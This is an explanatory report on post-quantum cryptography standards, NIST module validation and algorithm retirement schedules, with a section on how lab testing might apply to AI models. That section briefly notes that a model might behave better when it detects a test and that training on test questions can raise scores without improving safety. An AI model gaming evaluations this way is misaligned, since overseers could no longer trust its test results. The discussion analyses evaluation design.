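| Category | At least as hard as | Gates | Lattice standards aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding an AES-128 key | 2^143 | ML-KEM-512 |
| 2 | Finding two files with the same 256-bit fingerprint | 2^146 | ML-DSA-44 |
| 3 | Finding an AES-192 key | 2^207 | ML-KEM-768, ML-DSA-65 |
| 4 | Finding two files with the same 384-bit fingerprint | 2^210 | None |
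| 5 | Finding an AES-256 key | 2^272 | ML-KEM-1024, ML-DSA-87 |

### From 69 candidates to a handful of standards

NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete, more than four times as many as it had for AES. Cryptographers broke several within weeks. In January 2019 NIST kept 26 for a second round, and in July 2020 it named seven finalists, plus eight alternates that it thought might need more study.

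In July 2022 NIST chose four algorithms to standardize. Kyber is for agreeing on keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ are for signatures. All but SPHINCS+ use structured lattices. NIST picked SPHINCS+, which relies only on hash functions, partly so that signatures would not all depend on lattices. SPHINCS+ signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of Dilithium.

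Patents caused more trouble than they had with AES. Outsiders held patents that might cover Kyber, so NIST negotiated licenses itself and warned that it might switch to another finalist, NTRU, if the talks failed. The talks succeeded later that year.

In August 2024, after eight years of work by NIST's count, the Secretary of Commerce approved the first three standards, which renamed the algorithms. Kyber, now ML-KEM, has spread fastest. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers support it, as do Signal and iMessage.

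| Standard name | Name in the competition | Purpose | Mathematics | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Kyber | Agreeing on a key | Structured lattices | FIPS 203, August 2024 |
| ML-DSA | Dilithium | Signatures | Structured lattices | FIPS 204, August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | SPHINCS+ | Signatures | Hash functions | FIPS 205, August 2024 |
| FN-DSA | Falcon | Signatures | Structured lattices | Planned as FIPS 206, not yet final |
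| HQC | HQC | Agreeing on a key | Error-correcting codes | Chosen in March 2025, standard to follow |

Falcon has taken longer partly because it is hard to program safely. Its signing procedure uses numbers with fractional parts, which different processors can round differently, and small mistakes can leak the key. NIST still wants it because its signatures are less than a third the size of Dilithium's.

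NIST chose only Kyber for key agreement in 2022, so it continued to study four other candidates and later selected HQC. HQC hides a message among deliberate errors that only the key's owner can correct, so an advance against the lattice problems Kyber relies on would probably not affect it. Classic McEliece, an older code-based design, has withstood attacks for longer, but its public keys start at about 261,000 bytes. NIST also held back because ISO was already considering a standard for Classic McEliece, and it wanted to avoid creating a second, incompatible version.

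NIST issued a separate call in 2022 for more signature schemes, mainly to find ones that don't use structured lattices. It accepted 40 entries in 2023, and in October 2024 it advanced 14 of them to a second round. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a list of the project's publications, dates the report on the second round to May 2026.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow was one of three finalists for signatures. Ding and Schmidt had proposed it in 2005, eleven years before the competition began. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and the signer signs a document by finding a solution. This is hard for outsiders, but the signer knows a hidden structure that makes it easy.

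In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His attack could recover the private key for the second-round category 1 version of Rainbow in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. The designers could have enlarged the keys to compensate, but Rainbow's keys were already very large, and NIST dropped it.

SIKE failed even more completely. Its public key is an elliptic curve, and the private key describes a secret route to it from a standard starting curve. To combine their routes into a shared key, two people must each also reveal where their route takes certain points. On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed how to recover the secret route from those extra points, using a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Without a quantum computer, they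 broke the category 1 version in about an hour on a single processor core. The category 5 version, meant to be as strong as AES-256, took less than a day.

NIST standardized neither design, so in that sense the competition worked. NIST had made SIKE an alternate in 2020 because it wanted the design studied further, and it had never considered Rainbow suitable for general use. A committee in a hurry might have adopted SIKE, which had the smallest keys of any key-establishment candidate.

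But the damaging attacks came later than in the AES competition, where they all came in the first round. One post-quantum design fell after four years of public scrutiny and another after almost five. The key idea in the attack on SIKE came from a branch of mathematics that few cryptographers had studied, so more years of study by the same people might not have exposed it. Surviving a competition is therefore weaker evidence for a design based on newer mathematics than for one like AES.

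Daniel Bernstein, one of the cryptographers who documented the Dual EC affair, tried to measure this in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). He counted a submission as broken if its smallest version had turned out easier to break than AES-128. About half of the 69 submissions were broken by this measure. About a quarter of those still unbroken at the end of the first round failed later, as did more than a third of those that NIST selected for the second round. These results suggest that NIST's selection did not guarantee safety. They do not prove that NIST chose badly, since analysts probably concentrated on the designs still in contention.

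In 2019, before researchers broke SIKE, Google and Cloudflare tested it on real traffic. They combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve method, an arrangement cryptographers call a hybrid, and made each connection's key from both results. An attacker would have had to break both methods to read the traffic, so breaking SIKE did not expose the traffic to anyone without a quantum computer.

### Bernstein's complaints about NIST

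Bernstein was also the competition's most persistent critic, and he had a stake in the outcome. He had helped design SPHINCS+, which won, and Classic McEliece and NTRU Prime, which competed with Kyber.

One complaint was about ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of Kyber. In 2022 an Israeli military cryptography unit published an improved attack that appeared to need slightly fewer than the 2^143 gates required for category 1. NIST replied that counting gates leaves out the work of fetching data from memory. The attack needs an enormous amount of memory, so the total work would be greater than the gate count.

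Bernstein accepted that memory adds to the work of an attack but argued in October 2023 that NIST had badly overstated how much, by multiplying two figures that it should have added. Suppose each step of an attack takes 2^25 operations for arithmetic and the equivalent of 2^35 for memory. The step takes the equivalent of 2^25 + 2^35 operations in total, which is barely more than 2^35. Multiplying the two gives 2^60, which makes the attack seem to need about 30 million times more work than it does. Dustin Moody, who led the project at NIST, told *New Scientist* that NIST disagreed with the analysis. He said there was no scientific certainty on the question and intelligent people could hold different views.

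Both sides accepted AES-128 as the benchmark, but they could still disagree because NIST had never specified how to count memory when measuring the difficulty of an attack. The practical stakes were small, since even an attack that needed a million times fewer gates than the target would take about 2^123, which nobody could run. NIST also recommends the larger ML-KEM-768 by default. It is harder to dismiss Bernstein's broader point that attacks on lattices had kept improving and NIST approved a version with almost no security margin.

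The other complaint was about the NSA. Bernstein asked for NIST's records under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2022 and sued that August, saying NIST had not produced them. NIST then released documents in stages. By Bernstein's account, they showed that NIST had met with the NSA more often than it had disclosed, and that an early list of the project's team included NSA staff. Bernstein considered this a breach of the openness NIST had promised after Dual EC.

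NIST had never hidden that it consulted the NSA, as the law requires, and it maintained that its own staff made the decisions. The NSA's Rob Joyce told Bloomberg in 2022 there were "no backdoors" in the new algorithms. He also said the NSA had not entered the competition, though its mathematicians had tried to break the candidates.

There is no evidence that the NSA weakened any of the chosen designs. Academics and companies had designed them in public, and the constants have published explanations, so the NSA had much less opportunity to weaken them than it had with Dual EC. But an adviser that secretly knew how to attack a design could also do harm by steering NIST toward it, and a public specification would not reveal that. NIST could easily have published full minutes of the meetings, which would have answered part of the suspicion.

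Bernstein also wanted NIST to protect hybrids. In November 2024, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a timetable for retiring RSA and elliptic curves. In the mailing-list discussion *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Bernstein and Mattsson, 2024), Bernstein asked NIST to retire elliptic curves used alone sooner, and to state clearly that this did not discourage hybrids that combine them with a post-quantum method.

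### Anthropic's lattice papers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems, including versions of the problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Unreleased Claude models had produced the research. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks earlier. Several of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts from universities and industry that had just formed to assess such discoveries.

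Two numbers describe the size of these lattices. The degree, n, is the length of each block of numbers that the designers shift along to make new equations. The rank, k, is roughly how many blocks there are. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as about n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this is n^O(log n), where O(log n) means at most a constant times log n.

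That is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected. With a multiplier of 1 and logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) rises from 2^64 to 2^81 when n doubles from 256 to 512, whereas 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512. Doubling the degree would therefore add much less security than designers thought. The algorithm gets this advantage from the pattern in the blocks. Ryan explains that earlier practical attacks essentially ignored that pattern and treated structured lattices as unstructured.

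The result does not threaten the sizes people use, because the multiplier in the exponent is enormous. A multiplier of only 16 would turn 2^64 into 2^1024. Under assumptions that favor the attacker, CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still infeasible.

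ML-KEM and ML-DSA also avoid the weakness because their stronger versions keep n at 256 and increase the rank, and the computation the new algorithm needs rises steeply with rank. FN-DSA is more exposed in principle, because its stronger version doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024. Ryan finds no practical attack on any of the three, but thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of all their keys.

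Lattice cryptography has had false alarms. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, announced a fast quantum algorithm for LWE, and others found a fatal error within eight days. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes another claim, which three researchers refuted that August by showing that the algorithm could not work. Anthropic's algorithm is a real advance, though on a narrower problem. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

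In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) treats the result as a reason to regret NIST's choice of structured lattices. He had asked in 2022 why NIST would "dance on the ledge" by using them when it could accept larger keys and a problem less likely to have a clever solution, and he never got a convincing answer. Anthropic's other papers support his preference. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and three of the papers strengthened the case for trusting those lattices.

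Aaronson wrote that before the main paper came out. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update, which adds that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the computation a higher rank requires. NIST's reliance on structure has not failed so far, and it made the new methods efficient enough for browsers to adopt quickly.

### What the reviewers and NIST advised

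Anthropic said the findings lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA but concluded that its method could not become a practical threat. CIRG, however, expected improvements to the attack soon and left open whether the improvements would ever matter for real systems.

CIRG still recommended moving to post-quantum cryptography without delay, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advised adopters to use the highest security level their application can support, to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also strongly urged NIST and other bodies to standardize more public-key designs of different kinds, even if they are somewhat less efficient. It asked AI labs to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they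 had tried, because a failed attack is useful evidence only if others know about it.

On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies said AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Schneier (2026) was surprised, noting in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the new algorithms are all relatively young. A hybrid is the obvious answer to that worry, but the NSA does not require one in its own systems.

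NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned moves, starting with the most critical systems. It also said that NIST and other cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections because AI was making analytical tools more powerful.

More diverse standards will take time. NIST needed almost eight years to get from its call to the first three standards. When it chose HQC, it expected to finish that standard in 2027, ten years after HQC was submitted. If NIST wants another alternative soon, it will probably have to return to designs that researchers have already spent years trying to break, such as FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece, and accept the large keys that counted against them in the competition.

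## Testing products against the standard

A federal agency that follows NIST's advice to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography can buy a product containing ML-KEM only if the product's module, the part that does the cryptography, has passed official tests. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) describes the testing program as a joint effort with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Accredited private laboratories examine the modules, and government staff review the laboratories' reports and issue certificates. NIST counts more than 5,000 validated modules since the program began.

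The tests follow FIPS 140-3, which sets requirements for building a secure module around approved algorithms. Most of its content comes from ISO/IEC 19790, an international consensus standard that readers have to buy. Geomys, in *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026), calls FIPS 140-3 "basically an empty pointer" to that standard. NIST replaces or amends ISO's annexes through Special Publications. One of these publications refers readers to a web page, which is much easier to change. So even in cryptography, NIST tests products against a consensus standard that the government has made binding.

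### From source code to certificate

Filippo Valsorda, who offered the reward for explaining the elliptic-curve seeds, has a firm called Geomys that maintains cryptographic code for Google's programming language Go. Geomys took version 1.0.0 of the Go Cryptographic Module through the whole process in 2025 and 2026.

The process starts with a boundary around the code the laboratory will test. Go's *FIPS 140-3 Compliance* defines its cryptographic module as a set of packages in the language's standard library. Programmers use Go's ordinary public packages, which pass the cryptographic work to the module. A narrow boundary reduces the amount of testing but leaves more of the product unexamined.

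The algorithms are tested next, using NIST's automated protocol. A server supplies test inputs, the module computes the outputs, and the server checks them against the correct answers. For example, SHA-256 must turn the text "abc" into a fingerprint that begins with ba7816bf on every computer. The algorithm certificate for the module's next version has 3,366 rows, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), because it covers many algorithms on many combinations of operating system and processor.

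Random numbers have no correct output to compare against, so the laboratory collects samples from the source of randomness and estimates how unpredictable they are. This check caused much more trouble. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025) reports that the laboratory asked for 300 million extra samples for the next version. Geomys told its customers that the queue for this check alone had grown to as much as three months. NIST's comments then suggested that the laboratory should also have collected other data, under procedures that Geomys could not find published. Version 1.0.0 did not include its own validated source of randomness, so NIST's *Certificate #5247* gives "no assurance of the minimum strength" of the keys that version generates.

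Lightship Security, an accredited laboratory, tested version 1.0.0 as a whole. Lawlor, of Lightship, estimates in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (2025) that testing a simple module takes two to four months, and warns vendors that "close enough" will fail.

The laboratory then sends its report to the government. NIST's *Modules In Process* lists the stages that follow: a quick check of the submission, a wait for a reviewer, the review itself, rounds of comments with the laboratory, and a final check. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 October update* (2025) explains that NIST clarified a rule about self-tests while the firm was waiting, and the firm had to amend its code. The certificate, which lasts five years, arrived on April 27, 2026, fourteen months after Go's users first received the module.

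Go's certificate is for Level 1, the lowest of four. The table draws partly on SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a vendor's guide.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, with no special physical protection. Ordinary software can qualify. |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, and access according to the user's role |
| 3 | Resistance to tampering, and checks on each user's identity |
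| 4 | Detection of physical attacks and a response to them, including attacks that use abnormal voltage or temperature |

### Costs, queues and a deadline

Hardware takes longer to validate than software. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that validating a hardware security module, a device that guards valuable keys, can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. A software vendor can save money by putting its own name on a module that someone else has already validated.

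Until recently, modules spent most of their time in the government's queue. The table uses daily records from sec-certs for the Go module (*FIPS 140 MIP entry*) and two others. The three modules are not a random sample.

| Module | Days waiting for a reviewer | Days in review | Days resolving comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go Cryptographic Module 1.0.0 | 200 | 116 | 28 |
| Intel network controller | 250 | 50 | 41 |
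| Amazon server security chip | 329 | 25 | 23 |

The program was short of staff. Lawlor estimated in October 2025 that about 15 people ran it, with 236 modules in process, and counted seven validations in August and September. In 2024 NIST offered interim validations to modules submitted before January of that year (Corsec, *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*), but Lawlor says this did not shorten the wait much. The program then planned narrower reviews for some simple modules and hoped to clear the queue by mid-2026.

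By November 20, 2026, NIST had come fairly close to clearing the queue of modules waiting for a reviewer. Its *Modules In Process List* for that day still had 183 modules, but only 13 of the 173 listed by name were waiting for a reviewer. Another 74 were in review, and 68 were in the comment stage, 46 of them with the laboratories. The next version of Go's cryptographic module spent about seven months in the process, compared with eleven for version 1.0.0.

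After September 21, 2026, NIST moved certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list (Ivezic 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies can no longer rely on those modules for new systems. AMP's *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* points out that existing installations do not automatically become unusable, but vendors selling new products now need a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

Few of those certificates cover post-quantum algorithms. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found ML-KEM or ML-DSA in only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released both algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate 19 months later. The validation rule was meant to guarantee good cryptography, but it delayed post-quantum protection for organizations that had to use validated modules, while ordinary web users were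 getting that protection from their browsers.

### What the tests catch and what they miss

In the program's early years, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half of the modules they tested and in about a quarter of the algorithm implementations. Vendors had to fix these flaws to get a certificate, so the figures are good evidence that testing helps. But they are more than twenty years old and come from the agency that runs the program. The number of modules now in the comment stage shows that reviewers often want changes, although many of their comments may concern paperwork.

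Some certified products later proved weak. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an unsigned blog post, lists several well-known cases. In 2017 researchers found that a library from the chip maker Infineon built RSA keys from primes with a hidden pattern, which let attackers work out some private keys from the public ones. The keys encrypted and decrypted correctly, so a test that only checked for correct output would not have revealed the problem.

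Another case involved the YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely. In the certified model, data left over from the self-tests that FIPS required got into the first random numbers generated after startup, making them partly predictable. The ordinary consumer model did not have this flaw. Testing also cannot correct a bad standard. The program validated products that contained Dual EC because they had implemented it properly.

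Other failures happen outside the boundary. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, also by Hurst, describes flaws in U-Boot, a program that starts many devices and sometimes checks that their software is genuine. The signature calculation was sound, but attackers could exploit the ordinary code that decided which parts of a file the signature covered. Several validated modules rely on some version of U-Boot. Hurst advises Binarly, which found the flaws, but anyone can see from the certificates that they cover only the module.

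A certificate also covers only the exact version the laboratory tested, so it no longer applies if engineers fix a security flaw inside the boundary. Until the vendor gets the change approved, an agency must choose between software with a known flaw and software that NIST treats as providing no protection. Buyers had a similar problem with Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Kash (2007) reported in *Faulty criteria* that many products were near the end of their lives by the time they passed.

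Vendors cope by making the boundary smaller. Oracle moved the cryptography in its Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, into a separate module. According to Oracle's *FIPS 140-3 Kernel Module Implementation* (2026), the boundary therefore no longer changes when engineers rebuild the kernel. The Go team freezes a copy of its module for each submission, at least once a year, and keeps improving the code around it.

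NIST is trying to reduce delays mainly through automation. Algorithm testing is already automated. A newer project aims to let laboratories submit machine-readable evidence, to check it against the rules automatically and to process rounds of comments faster. According to Lawlor, it was still a prototype in October 2025. Software can easily spot a missing test result, but judging whether a design is sound is harder to automate.

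### What a laboratory would test in an AI model

The nearest AI equivalent of a cryptographic module is one fixed version of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But people use a larger system, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and permission to run programs. A laboratory that tested only the weights could miss dangers from the tools. If it tested the whole system, a change to any part could outdate the results.

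Shrinking the boundary would not help much. Nobody knows how to confine a model's honesty or its knowledge of weapons to a separate part of the weights, the way engineers can put encryption code in a separate file, and training that fixes one behavior can alter others. Some protections around a model do have clear boundaries, such as the systems that guard the weights against theft, control who can use the model and record what it does. Laboratories could test those much as they test cryptographic modules.

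Checking outputs against known answers is the hardest part of NIST's testing to copy for frontier AI. A mistake in SHA-256 code usually makes nearly every output wrong, so a modest number of test inputs will expose it. An AI model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and then comply, so testing it produces a failure rate, and someone has to judge whether each reply was dangerous.

Showing that a failure rate is low takes many trials. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent trial. It passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to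 100 failures daily.

Even this depends on the test requests resembling real ones. An attacker will search for the requests that work, and a model might behave better when it detects a test. The closest precedent in cryptographic validation is the check on randomness, which is also statistical. That check gave Geomys more trouble than any other step, and no such check could have revealed whether someone held the secret number behind Dual EC.

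Some re-testing would be easier for an AI model than for a cryptographic product, because a developer can run thousands of stored questions on a new version within hours. Expert attempts to defeat the model's safeguards take longer. But developers can train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it safer. Cryptographic testing mostly avoids this problem, because code that gives the correct SHA-256 output for every new input has implemented SHA-256.

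A wait of seven months, let alone nineteen, would be far too long for models that developers replace several times a year. Go partly solves this problem by letting programmers choose the latest certified module, one still in review, or the newest code. An AI company could likewise keep a tested version available for cautious customers while offering a newer one to everyone else, but this would not protect the public from the newer model.

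### What other compliance systems suggest

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, examines how a government might make AI companies protect their models from theft and misuse. It compares US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records and other fields. It does not cover NIST's cryptographic program, but it reports some of the same problems.

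The office that enforces the security of health records was understaffed, at one point having only 60 investigators to oversee more than a million organizations. Slow safety checks can also push people toward unchecked products. Delays in approving cloud services, for example, led some federal agencies to use unapproved ones.

Letting companies certify their own compliance worked badly. The Defense Department at first accepted contractors' own statements that they met its cybersecurity rules, but audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections. It now requires outside assessments for many contracts. Outside checks can also be poor. Some of the scanning tools used to certify businesses that handle payment cards missed known flaws. Experts told RAND that detailed rules are clear and easy to enforce but can encourage companies to complete checklists instead of thinking about security.

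Mitch and colleagues offer four options for AI: standards enforced by the government, approval for sale to federal agencies, certification by an industry body, and self-regulation with government help. They expect government-enforced standards to give the most security and impose the greatest burden. NIST's cryptographic program most resembles approval for federal sales, because it relies on federal purchasing and independent assessors. For AI, that option would not cover developers willing to give up federal business. RAND's ratings of the four options are informed judgments, because it had too little data on actual security to show which system works best.

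Governments began looking for ways to test computer security in the 1960s, when several people could first share one machine and military users worried about their secrets. In *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, former NSA general counsel Stewart Baker calls setting standards and testing against them the closest thing anyone has to an answer, but "at best a partial success". He expects the political reasons for the approach's failures to matter for AI as well. The cryptographic program supports this mixed verdict, and its testers had an advantage that AI testers lack, because cryptographic algorithms have right answers.

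### Laboratories without a pass mark

The laboratory system could still be useful for AI before anyone agrees on what counts as safe. Testing now often depends on separate agreements between developers and governments. For example, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced that the company had agreed in May 2026 to test its frontier models and safeguards with NIST's AI center (CAISI) and its British counterpart. Accredited laboratories could run the same tests on more developers' models and publish the results in a common format.

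Go's certificate is a good model for an AI test report because it lists the product, the tests and the laboratory, and includes a warning about what the tests did not establish. The AI report could list the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the number of attempts, the failure rate and anything the laboratory could not examine. Hospitals and banks could then set their own limits, and a regulator could add a legal limit later.

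Testing of this kind would also avoid some objections to licensing. An essay from the Committee for Justice, an advocacy group, criticizes drug approval as an expensive, slow and centralized way of granting permission, and argues against copying it for AI. A release need not wait for a laboratory report, but that also means a company could release a model that did badly. Some companies would also advertise that their models had been tested as if that meant they had been approved.

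The laboratories would need checking too, especially if developers were paying them. In cryptography, government staff review every report, which helps keep laboratories honest but created the queue. For AI, NIST could review only a sample of reports and test the laboratories directly. Researchers exposed the weak payment-card scanners by trying them on systems with known flaws. NIST could similarly give laboratories models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and withdraw accreditation from any laboratory that failed to notice the misbehavior.

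## Retiring old algorithms on a schedule

An algorithm can become weak long after laboratories have certified the products that contain it. NIST cannot recall those products, and an overnight ban would cut agencies off from banks, contractors and citizens who hadn't yet switched. NIST therefore announces years in advance when it will stop approving an algorithm. The delay gives vendors time to prepare, but it also let agencies keep using DES and Triple DES for about seven years after researchers demonstrated practical attacks on each.

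### Deprecated, then disallowed

Since 2011 NIST has published most of these dates in a guideline called SP 800-131A. An algorithm's status can depend on its key length and on what people use it for:

- **Acceptable:** NIST knows of no significant risk.
- **Deprecated:** Agencies may still use the algorithm, but they accept some risk.
- **Legacy use:** Agencies may use it only on data they have already protected, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.
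- **Disallowed:** Agencies may not use it for that purpose.

NIST publishes the schedule as a Special Publication, so it can change a date without the Secretary of Commerce's approval. It needs that approval to withdraw a FIPS.

The dates matter to vendors because they affect product validation. When NIST announced in 2022 that it would retire SHA-1 in 2030, it warned that after that, agencies would not be able to buy modules that still used it. It also advised vendors to submit new versions for validation early, since a queue usually forms before a deadline.

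### DES and Triple DES

NIST renewed DES in 1993, and the Deep Crack machine broke it in July 1998. In October 1999 NIST told agencies to use Triple DES in new systems and to keep plain DES only in old ones. The Secretary of Commerce withdrew DES in May 2005, and agencies then had two more years to replace their validated DES products. Triple DES was available throughout, so the delay was probably due more to the cost of changing equipment than to the lack of an alternative.

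Triple DES has longer keys but still encrypts only 64 bits at a time. After about 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes, have been encrypted with the same key, two of the encrypted blocks are likely to match. In the usual way of chaining blocks together, an attacker who finds a match can work out how two blocks of the original text differ. Cryptographers had long known this, and in August 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used it to steal a login cookie, the short secret a website uses to recognize a user. They needed about 785 gigabytes of encrypted web traffic, which they collected in less than two days.

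In 2017 NIST limited Triple DES users to 2^20 blocks (8 megabytes) per key, which stopped the Sweet32 attack wherever people obeyed the limit. In 2019 it deprecated Triple DES and gave agencies until the end of 2023 to stop encrypting with it.

### SHA-1

A SHA-1 fingerprint has 160 bits, so finding two files with the same fingerprint should take about 2^80 tries. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that needed only 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer. The attack was still impractical, but in 2006 NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

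In February 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Agencies that met the extended deadline had stopped signing with SHA-1 three years earlier.

Cryptographers had predicted roughly when such an attack would become affordable. In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel estimated that it would cost $2.77 million that year, $700,000 by 2015 and $173,000 by 2018. The team that carried it out put the cost at about $110,000 at the cheapest cloud prices. In 2020 Leurent and Thomas Peyrin estimated that a more dangerous version, in which the attacker chooses how each file begins, would cost about $45,000.

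Browser makers set their own deadline and stopped trusting website certificates signed with SHA-1 in early 2017. The companies that issue certificates had agreed to stop using SHA-1 by early 2016. That year, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, still let the payment company Worldpay obtain a few more SHA-1 certificates because thousands of its card terminals could not accept any other kind.

| Algorithm | Warning | End of approval | Lag |
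|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Cost estimate for a key-search machine, 1977 | May 2005 | 28 years |
| DES | Deep Crack, July 1998 | May 2005 | 7 years |
| Triple DES, for encryption | Cookie theft, August 2016 | End of 2023 | 7 years |
| SHA-1, for new signatures | Theoretical attack, February 2005 | End of 2013 | 9 years |
| SHA-1, for all uses | Theoretical attack, February 2005 | End of 2030 | 26 years |
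| RSA and elliptic curves | Shor's quantum algorithm, 1994 | End of 2035 | 41 years |

The longest lags are less dangerous than their length suggests. Many remaining uses of SHA-1 are safe even if an attacker can find two files with the same hash, and Shor's algorithm is harmless until someone builds a large quantum computer. The seven-year lags are more worrying because they began with attacks that worked.

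### The deadlines for post-quantum cryptography

NIST wants to retire RSA and elliptic curves before a quantum computer can break them. Its 2024 draft timetable, IR 8547, would have deprecated the weakest approved versions, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030 and disallowed all versions after 2035. NIST released the final report on October 27 (NIST 2026). It keeps the 2035 date (EconoTimes 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*) but deprecates every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). The broader deprecation makes sense because a longer RSA key adds much less protection against a quantum computer than against an ordinary one. Ivezic adds that NIST confirmed a way to validate products that use hybrid key agreement, which Bernstein had wanted NIST to protect.

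By then the President had set earlier deadlines for some systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. But the order itself, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), applies the early deadlines only to "high value assets" and to systems whose failure could do severe harm, and it excludes national security systems. Agencies must use post-quantum key agreement in the covered systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Key agreement comes first because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it once they have a working quantum computer, whereas they can't forge signatures until they have one.

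The Office of Management and Budget gave agencies their instructions two days later. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gives them until 2035 to move their remaining systems.

The NSA sets separate deadlines for national security systems. In October the NSA (2026) repeated that all new commercial systems of this kind must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027.

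| Deadline | Who must act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Buyers of new commercial national security systems | Systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms |
| January 2, 2030 | Federal agencies | Support TLS 1.3, the version of the web's security protocol best suited to the new methods |
| 2030 | Owners of older national security systems | Phase out systems that cannot support the new algorithms |
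| End of 2030 | Agencies, for their most important systems | Post-quantum key agreement |
| End of 2030 | Certain federal contractors, under a planned rule | Follow NIST's FIPS, including the post-quantum ones |
| End of 2031 | Agencies, for their most important systems | Post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | Agencies, for everything else | Complete the move |

The government relies heavily on its purchasing power to meet these dates. In January 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) listed types of products that use the new standards, such as cloud services and web software. The budget office says agencies should require post-quantum cryptography when they buy those types of products. The President also ordered officials to propose the contractor rule by December 19 and told NIST to speed up product validation. But the order depends on funding from Congress,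 and it gives nobody a right to sue if an agency falls behind.

### The NSA's December advisory

After the AI companies' private disclosures, the NSA (2026) used its advisory of December 2, 2026, to ask operators of national security systems to:

- make an inventory of the public-key algorithms, signatures and firmware checks they use
- give priority to quantum-resistant signatures on firmware, the built-in software that runs a device
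- write the NSA's approved algorithms into purchasing contracts and prefer validated products
- plan the replacement of equipment already in the field, including hardware where necessary
- make sure systems have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms
- track and report the systems that remain vulnerable

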